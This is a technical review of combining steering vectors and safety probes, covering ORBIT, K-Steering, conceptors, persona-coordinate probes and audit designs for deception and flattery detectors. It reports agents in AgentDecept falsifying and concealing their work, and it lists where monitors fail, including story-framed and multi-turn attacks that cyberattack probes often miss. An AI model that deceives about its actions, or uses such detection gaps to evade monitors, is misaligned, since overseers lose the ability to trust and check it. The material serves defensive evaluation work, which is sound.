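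On Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards unbiased answers scored 100 on its own, and steering towards German scored 88. Combining the two by plain addition scored 0, which means that at least one requirement failed completely. This suggests that plain addition badly needed retuning, and weaker steering might have avoided the failure.

The trained gates show that good strengths for a pair of concepts can differ greatly from good strengths for each concept alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, two separately trained gates had the same sign 71% of the time. After joint training, they had the same sign 39% of the time and were more often strongly active together. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, so their low cosine similarity didn't mean their strengths could be chosen independently.

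Gurgurov and colleagues also divide the length of the combined push by the sum of the separate lengths. This ratio rose from 0.765 to 0.793 with joint training, which they interpret as retaining more of the steering strength. However, two perpendicular pushes give a ratio of 0.71 when their lengths are equal and 0.79 when one is three times as long as the other. The increase could therefore come from more unequal lengths instead of less cancellation.

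Joint gates preserved general knowledge better than plain addition. Across two Llama models, average accuracy on four question sets was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates for two concepts and 41.6% with plain addition.

None of the combinations contained two safety concepts. Each pair consisted of a language and one behaviour, and each three-way combination consisted of a language, a style and one safety behaviour. Each new combination also needs new training, which takes about four and a half minutes on one A100 processor. Training all 45 pairs of ten concepts would therefore take about 3.4 hours, not counting the individual gates or any search over settings. The best available estimate of performance without that training is 64.8, the score for separately trained gates, which is lower than the score for prompting.

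Gurgurov and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAT-Steer but found it difficult to tune, and the second concept often had little visible effect. They caution that this doesn't show the method is ineffective in general.

### ORBIT: rotating instead of adding

ORBIT rotates part of the activation towards the desired concepts. It starts with two directions per concept: the difference of means and the main remaining direction in which the example pairs vary. Together, these directions span a subspace, and the method splits each activation into a part inside it and a part outside:

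h = h_in + h_out

For each concept k, ORBIT computes h·v_k, where v_k is the difference of means scaled to length 1. If this number is negative, the concept gets a weight equal to its size; otherwise the weight is zero. The target direction t is the weighted sum of the v_k, rescaled to length 1. If any weight is positive, the new activation is

h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_out

ORBIT changes only the direction of h_in, so the activation keeps its length. It does this at two points in every layer. An optional boost then adds a small vector for each concept with a positive weight.

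This procedure can erase a concept that the activation already expresses. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, the extra directions play no part, and h_in = (−3, 4). If the first concept gets a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 0, then t = (1, 0) and the rotation turns h_in into (5, 0). The length is still 5, but the second concept's component has gone from 4 to 0. The boost wouldn't restore it, because the second concept's weight is zero.

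The main test used five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, when the researchers steered towards two traits at once.

| Model | Unsteered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

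Replies were also slightly more coherent with ORBIT than with plain addition. In three of the ten pairs, both traits come from the set of deception, evil and sycophancy, so this experiment is closer to a test of co-occurring safety concepts than the experiments with languages. But the researchers steered towards these traits, whereas a developer would usually want less of them. Their only test of suppression weakened an expert tone while strengthening a casual one.

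The gains weren't always balanced. When the researchers steered three conversational tones together in Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points on average, the same as with plain addition.

A comparison of ORBIT with simpler ways of combining separate rotations tested whether the shared subspace matters. In Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. The simpler combinations left sycophancy between 1.88 and 2.00.

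Rotation may explain less than half of ORBIT's improvement. For pairs of traits in Qwen, the average score was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the standard boost. The unsteered score was 1.66 in the main test and 2.13 in this one, so the boost supplied more than half of the gain on either baseline. Since the boost is a form of addition, much of ORBIT's advantage may come from making small, selective additions throughout the model.

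Plain addition was more restricted in this comparison. It acted at a single layer, with one overall strength for each combination of concepts, set as high as possible while keeping the text coherent. Tuning a separate strength for each concept could have corrected an imbalance between them.

ORBIT needs no training for a new combination, although the researchers calibrated the boost each time. On 15 random pairs from a wider set of 13 traits, it scored 4.67, compared with 3.51 for plain addition and 3.14 without steering. Its coherence was four points lower than plain addition's. The extra computation is a few projections at each layer.

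ORBIT's advantage seems to depend on the concepts. In tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, it scored higher than plain addition when the target language was English (77.9 against 70.6) but lower when the target was Arabic (22.4 against 26.5), and its overall average was slightly lower.

### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), lets the direction of steering depend on the current activation, as dual steering does. It trains one neural network to recognise several concepts in an activation. During generation, it calculates which small change would most increase the network's scores for the desired concepts:

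h′ = h + η∇S(h)

Here S is the combined score, ∇S is its gradient with respect to the activation, and η is the size of the step.

Steering with the gradient can in principle handle interactions between concepts. Suppose the network's score for falsehood is x(1 − 2y), where x and y are two entries of the activation and y represents flattery. Increasing x raises the score when y = 0 but lowers it when y = 1. The gradient changes sign between these cases, so it pushes x in opposite directions, whereas a fixed vector always pushes x the same way.

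K-Steering loses this advantage if its classifier is linear. The classifier's output for a concept is then w·h + b, whose gradient is always w, so the method only adds fixed probe vectors, though their weights may change. Gurgurov and colleagues say in an appendix that their version of K-Steering uses a shared linear classifier. If that description is right, its low score of 43.2 is weak evidence of how well the nonlinear method works.

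The comparison in *ORBIT* did use a nonlinear network, with three layers, and K-Steering barely changed the traits. However, that comparison used only one gradient step per token, and *Beyond Linear Steering* reports that more, smaller steps improve the results. Both comparisons may therefore underestimate K-Steering.

K-Steering's datasets cover conversational tones and debating styles, not safety concepts. A developer could steer towards any subset of the concepts the network was trained on without retraining it, but would have to train it again to add a new concept. Each steering step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the network for every token, which takes more compute than adding vectors.

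### Conceptors: replacing a direction with a matrix

A single vector can't represent a concept that varies along several directions. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a matrix instead:

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

R is the average of xxᵀ over the concept's training activations x, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how selective the conceptor is. Along a direction where R has strength σ, the conceptor keeps σ/(σ + λ) of the activation. It therefore preserves directions that are prominent in the training examples and shrinks the others. To steer, the researchers replace h with a multiple of Ch or a mixture of h and Ch.

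Conceptors can be combined without returning to the training data:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

If A keeps a share a of some direction and B keeps a share b, then A AND B keeps ab/(a + b − ab), which is never more than the smaller of a and b. The table shows results for made-up values of a and b.

| Direction | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
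|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Specific to B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Shared | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Two nearly perpendicular concepts share almost no directions, so AND shrinks nearly everything. This makes the name AND misleading when a reply contains both concepts. If falsehood and flattery have perpendicular directions, a reply with both has an activation close to their sum, and AND would remove both parts while OR would keep them.

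The researchers tested AND in Gemma-2-2B on two pairs of concepts: political leaning with sentiment, and abortion with LGBTQ rights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the concepts' main subspaces was 0.19 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second. Each pair had 300 multiple-choice questions, and each question had one answer that fitted both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. The table shows average probabilities before and after steering.

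| Pair | "Both", with AND | First concept only, with AND NOT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and political leaning | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.33 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.27 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND is useful only when the concepts overlap. Yet it raised the probability of "both" by six points for political leaning and sentiment, which overlap little, and by five points for the second pair. The pairs differed in the model's final choices, where "both" didn't become more common for political leaning and sentiment. AND NOT gave clearer evidence of selectivity on the second pair, where it also lowered the probability of "LGBTQ rights only" from 0.31 to 0.22.

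These tests don't compare conceptors with summed vectors, and neither pair involves a safety behaviour such as deception. The researchers did compare single conceptors with addition on 500 prompts about sentiment. The conceptor beat the unsteered model 68% of the time, while two additive methods did so 56% of the time. But neither additive method used the usual difference between positive and negative examples.

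The conceptors were built from both sides of each concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. A deception conceptor built this way would preserve the directions along which honest and deceptive text differ, without specifying which way to move along them. A developer who wanted more honesty would need to add that information.

Building a conceptor takes about 30 seconds per concept in Gemma-2-9B, and combining existing ones requires no training. But a conceptor is a matrix, so it is much larger than a vector. For activations with 4,096 entries, the matrix has almost 17 million.

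### Reading deception and sycophancy in persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested whether probes transfer better when they use only directions that distinguish one persona from another.

For deception, the researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", and seven honest ones, such as a "fact checker". For sycophancy, they used five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic characters. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three perpendicular directions, p₁, p₂ and p₃, along which these averages varied most. Each reply in a separate dataset then became just three numbers:

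(h·p₁, h·p₂, h·p₃)

A logistic regression probe on these numbers is still a linear probe on the original activation, but its direction must be a weighted sum of p₁, p₂ and p₃. This restriction makes the probe much less able to overfit, which matters because the training sets contained only 84 to 599 examples. The restriction can't remove confounding or cross-talk along the persona directions themselves.

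The researchers used five deception and five sycophancy datasets, training probes on one dataset and testing them on another. Persona coordinates improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some probes that already worked well got worse, including some tested on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and most of the improvement was in transfer between the groups.

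Some of these differences may be noise, because the sycophancy test sets contained only 22 to 40 examples. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.08. The researchers saw broadly similar results in Llama 3-8B but didn't test other model families.

They also built coordinates from the deceptive and sycophantic characters together. Probes using these coordinates transferred better between many of the deception and sycophancy datasets. Such probes could suit a general alarm for harmful behaviour, but if a probe treats the two concepts alike, an operator can't tell which one it detected. The datasets label deception and sycophancy separately, so the study doesn't show how either probe scores a reply that contains both.

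Persona coordinates might even worsen the false alarms that Gupta and colleagues found on role-play. If playing a dishonest character moves an activation towards the deceptive end of these directions, a probe could flag the character's lines as readily as a real lie. Testing the probes on recited excuses and other harmless fiction would show whether this happens.

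## How can a probe or steering vector be tested for co-occurring concepts?

Suppose a developer has a probe for known falsehoods and wants to know whether it still works when the model flatters the user. The test needs replies in which falsehood and flattery vary independently, a threshold chosen in advance, and a separate result for each combination. The numbers in the following example are invented.

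### Testing a probe

The developer collects 400 questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, the developer writes a true reply and a false reply, each in one version with a compliment and one without. Replies without a compliment open with a neutral sentence of the same length, so that the flattering replies aren't longer. The user states no view, so the replies can't differ in whether they agree with the user. The compliments need varied wording, because otherwise the test might only measure the probe's response to a single phrase such as "You are brilliant."

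The developer then sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of a separate batch of plain, true replies, and keeps it fixed for all 1,600 test replies. Within each cell, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 2.33.

| Replies | Average score, true | Average score, false | False alarms | Falsehoods caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 4 | 4 of 400 (1%) | 381 of 400 (95%) | 0.998 |
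| Flattering | 0.5 | 1 | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 37 of 400 (9%) | 0.64 |
| Mixture with 10% flattering | 0.05 | 3.7 | 1.3% | 87% | 0.97 |

A developer who saw only the last row would probably approve the probe. Its AUROC in that row is 0.97 because flattering falsehoods make up only a tenth of the falsehoods in the mixture. With equal numbers of examples in all four cells, it would be 0.85.

The interaction contrast on the average scores is 1 − 4 − 0.5 + 0 = −3.5. If the effects added, flattering falsehoods would average 4.5 instead of 1, and the probe would catch 98% of them. A separate threshold for flattering replies wouldn't help, because keeping false alarms at 1% among them would require a threshold of 2.83, which catches only 3% of the flattering falsehoods. The developer would have to retrain the probe on all four kinds of reply, then test it on new questions and new compliments.

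The contrast is easier to interpret next to the main effect of falsehood. A falsehood raises the average score by 4 in plain replies and by 0.5 in flattering ones, for a sum of 4.5. The method in *PRISM* (2026) divides both this sum and the contrast by 4, which gives a main effect of 1.125 and an interaction of −0.875. The interaction is 78% as large as the main effect. *PRISM* reports typical interactions 30% to 34% as large as the main effects when a language model that grades text receives instructions about two properties at once.

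### How many examples does the "both" cell need?

A developer needs about 1.96²p(1 − p)/w² examples to estimate a detection rate p to within ±w with 95% confidence. The interaction contrast combines four rates, each with its own error, so estimating it to the same precision can take four times as many examples per cell. The table assumes rates of 50%, which require the most examples.

| Margin of error | Examples in the "both" cell, for its detection rate | Examples in every cell, for the contrast |
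|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 384 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 1,537 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 4,268 |

About 100 examples are therefore enough to notice a collapse in a probe's catch rate, and about 400 give a useful estimate of that rate. In the constructed audit, the probe catches 37 of 400 examples, which gives an interval of roughly 7% to 12%. Even if a probe catches all of 100 examples, its true miss rate could still be about 3%.

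Random sampling rarely yields enough replies that combine the target concepts. If 2% of replies state a known falsehood and 5% flatter, independently of each other, only one reply in 1,000 does both. Finding 400 such replies would take a sample of about 400,000, so the developer has to write or generate the examples instead.

The threshold needs plenty of data too. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a limit on how far the true false-alarm rate can exceed its target when a developer sets the threshold on m harmless examples. With probability 1 − δ, the excess is at most

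√(log(2/δ) / 2m)

For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a target of 1% guarantees only a rate below 5.3%. This bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores and any target. With a 1% target, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.8% for 1,000 examples, but it could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5% for 100.

### Running several probes side by side

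If a monitor runs ten independent probes and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, the monitor flags 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of them, or about 9.6%. Correlated errors change this figure. The table assumes that the ten scores are jointly normal, with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between scores | Harmless inputs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.9% |
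| 1 | 1.0% |

The figure could also reach 10% if no two probes ever flagged the same harmless input.

A developer can check whether two detectors err independently by counting the false alarms they share. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this for two detectors of AI-written text on 1.77 million pages known to be human-written. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. On AI-written text, however, their misses had a correlation of 0.27 in one dataset. Independent false alarms don't guarantee independent misses, so a developer has to check both.

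Probes for related concepts may overlap much more. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares five detectors for different ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, and reports a correlation of 0.937 between the scores of two of them. When two probes agree this closely, the second adds few false alarms but also little information about which problem is present.

The simplest correction is to divide the tolerated false-alarm rate by the number of probes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that this works regardless of how the errors are correlated. With a combined limit of 1%, ten probes would each be allowed 0.1%. In the constructed audit, this raises the falsehood probe's threshold from 2.33 to 3.09. The probe then catches 82% of plain falsehoods instead of 95%, and 2% of flattering ones instead of 9%. Monitoring more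 concepts therefore makes each probe less sensitive unless the operator accepts more false alarms.

### Three kinds of deception, one alarm

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of combined alarm on AI agents. The agents carried out simulated everyday tasks, such as returning an Amazon order, under pressures such as a conflicting instruction from someone in authority. A language model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions to check for falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

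The researchers trained one linear probe for each of three kinds of deception. The combined detector raises an alarm if any probe crosses its threshold. The table shows how many deceptive runs by Gemini agents each detector caught at three false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification only | 37 | 0.979 | 7 (19%) | 21 (57%) | 37 (100%) |
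| Any of the three | 39 | 0.943 | 7 (18%) | 14 (36%) | 29 (74%) |

At a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined detector missed nearly two thirds of the deceptive runs, despite its AUROC of 0.943. There were only 39 such runs, so the 95% interval for its detection rate is wide, from about 23% to 52%.

The combined detector also caught fewer runs than the falsification probe alone. If the falsification probe had kept the same threshold, extra probes could only have added alarms, so holding the combined false-alarm rate at 2% probably required stricter thresholds. The two additional probes covered only two more deceptive runs, and the combined detector missed at least seven falsifications that the single probe had caught.

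Even these false-alarm rates are lower than an operator would see. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds per neutral turn but counted detections per run, and benchmark runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs.

The results don't show how the probes handle mixed deception, because the judge gave each misleading event only one main type. If an agent claims to have imported all ten files when two failed, the judge labels the claim as falsifying, even though it also hides the failures. A run can have several types only if it contains separate misleading events. The probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the Gemini agents' transcripts, not the activations of the model that wrote the deceptive reports.

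### What deployment demands

A probe in a commercial product also has to handle a huge number of harmless requests. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their cyberattack probes, they gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity requests.

Ordinary requests get a large weight because attacks are rare. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks. The probe the researchers selected misclassifies 0.7% of ordinary requests and 8.6% of attacks, so it would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A monitor can reduce these errors by passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of the test requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

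The researchers deliberately tested the probes on kinds of data they had not used to set the thresholds. The table compares their selected probe, which uses the highest-scoring stretch of a request, with a linear probe that averages over all tokens.

| Test requests | Error | Selected probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests | False alarms | 6.7% | 11.4% |
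| Direct attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks added | Misses | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 63.3% |

The study covers one kind of misuse and doesn't combine it with a second safety concept. The jailbreaks and stories come close to such a test, because the researchers built them from direct attacks. Story framing made attacks much harder for both probes to detect, while jailbreaks made them easier for one probe to detect and harder for the other.

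But the four-cell design is missing its cell of harmless requests with the same jailbreaks or story framing. The selected probe may catch jailbroken attacks because it detects the attack or because it responds to the jailbreak. Adding the same jailbreaks to harmless requests would separate these explanations, much as comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic separates harm from topic.

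### Testing steering vectors

To test steering vectors, the developer measures how each vector affects every concept, then applies the vectors in pairs and compares each pair's effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The prompts have to give each behaviour a chance to appear, so Ong and colleagues used six sets, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. They also found, for each vector, the widest range of strengths that didn't make the text degenerate.

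In this constructed example, the developer steers against flattery and known falsehood and generates 400 replies per condition. The last column shows how many replies pass all three checks.

| Steering | No flattery | No known falsehood | Coherent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 98% | 29% |
| Against flattery | 80% | 55% | 96% | 42% |
| Against falsehood | 48% | 85% | 95% | 39% |
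| Both, if the effects add | 78% | 80% | 93% | – |
| Both, measured | 76% | 74% | 80% | 34% |

The rates for flattery and falsehood are 2 and 6 points below the additive prediction, both within the margin of error of about 9 points. The 13-point shortfall in coherence is well outside its margin of 5 points. Testing a single vector scaled to the same length as the sum would show whether this shortfall comes from steering too strongly.

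When both vectors are applied, the results look fine for each behaviour measured separately, but only 34% of replies are coherent, honest and free of flattery. This is partly because incoherent replies can pass the honesty and flattery checks. With steering against flattery alone, 42% of replies meet all three criteria.

An average over separate scores would hide the problem. The harmonic mean that Kang and colleagues used would be 77% here.

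In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of requirements that a program can check, such as an answer in Spanish with 10 to 50 words. They counted a reply as a success only if it met every requirement. On the main set of pairs in Qwen3-8B, 90.7% of replies succeeded with written instructions, compared with 1.6% with ordinary steering vectors. Even the successful steered replies scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the vectors had probably broken the model's output. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well gentler steering would handle combinations.

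*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a pair of steering vectors constructive if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score with its own vector alone. It calls the pair destructive if both traits fall by more than 20 points. These labels are useful for screening, but they can't distinguish an interaction from an ordinary side effect because they don't account for what each vector alone does to the other trait.

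Testing every pair takes many more replies as the number of concepts grows. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 replies per model to test 67 behaviours one at a time, or about 1,900 per behaviour. Testing all 2,211 pairs at the same rate would take about 4.2 million replies. A developer with ten concepts would have only 45 pairs to test, which would take 18,000 replies at 400 per pair.

Pair tests can also help predict how larger combinations behave. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports scores for 1,024 combinations of 16 steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 exam questions. When a predictive model included pairwise effects, its accuracy in ranking new combinations rose from 0.59 to 0.78, and the estimated residual fell from 0.64 to 0.39. Because much remains unexplained, a developer who plans to use three vectors together should test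 that exact combination.
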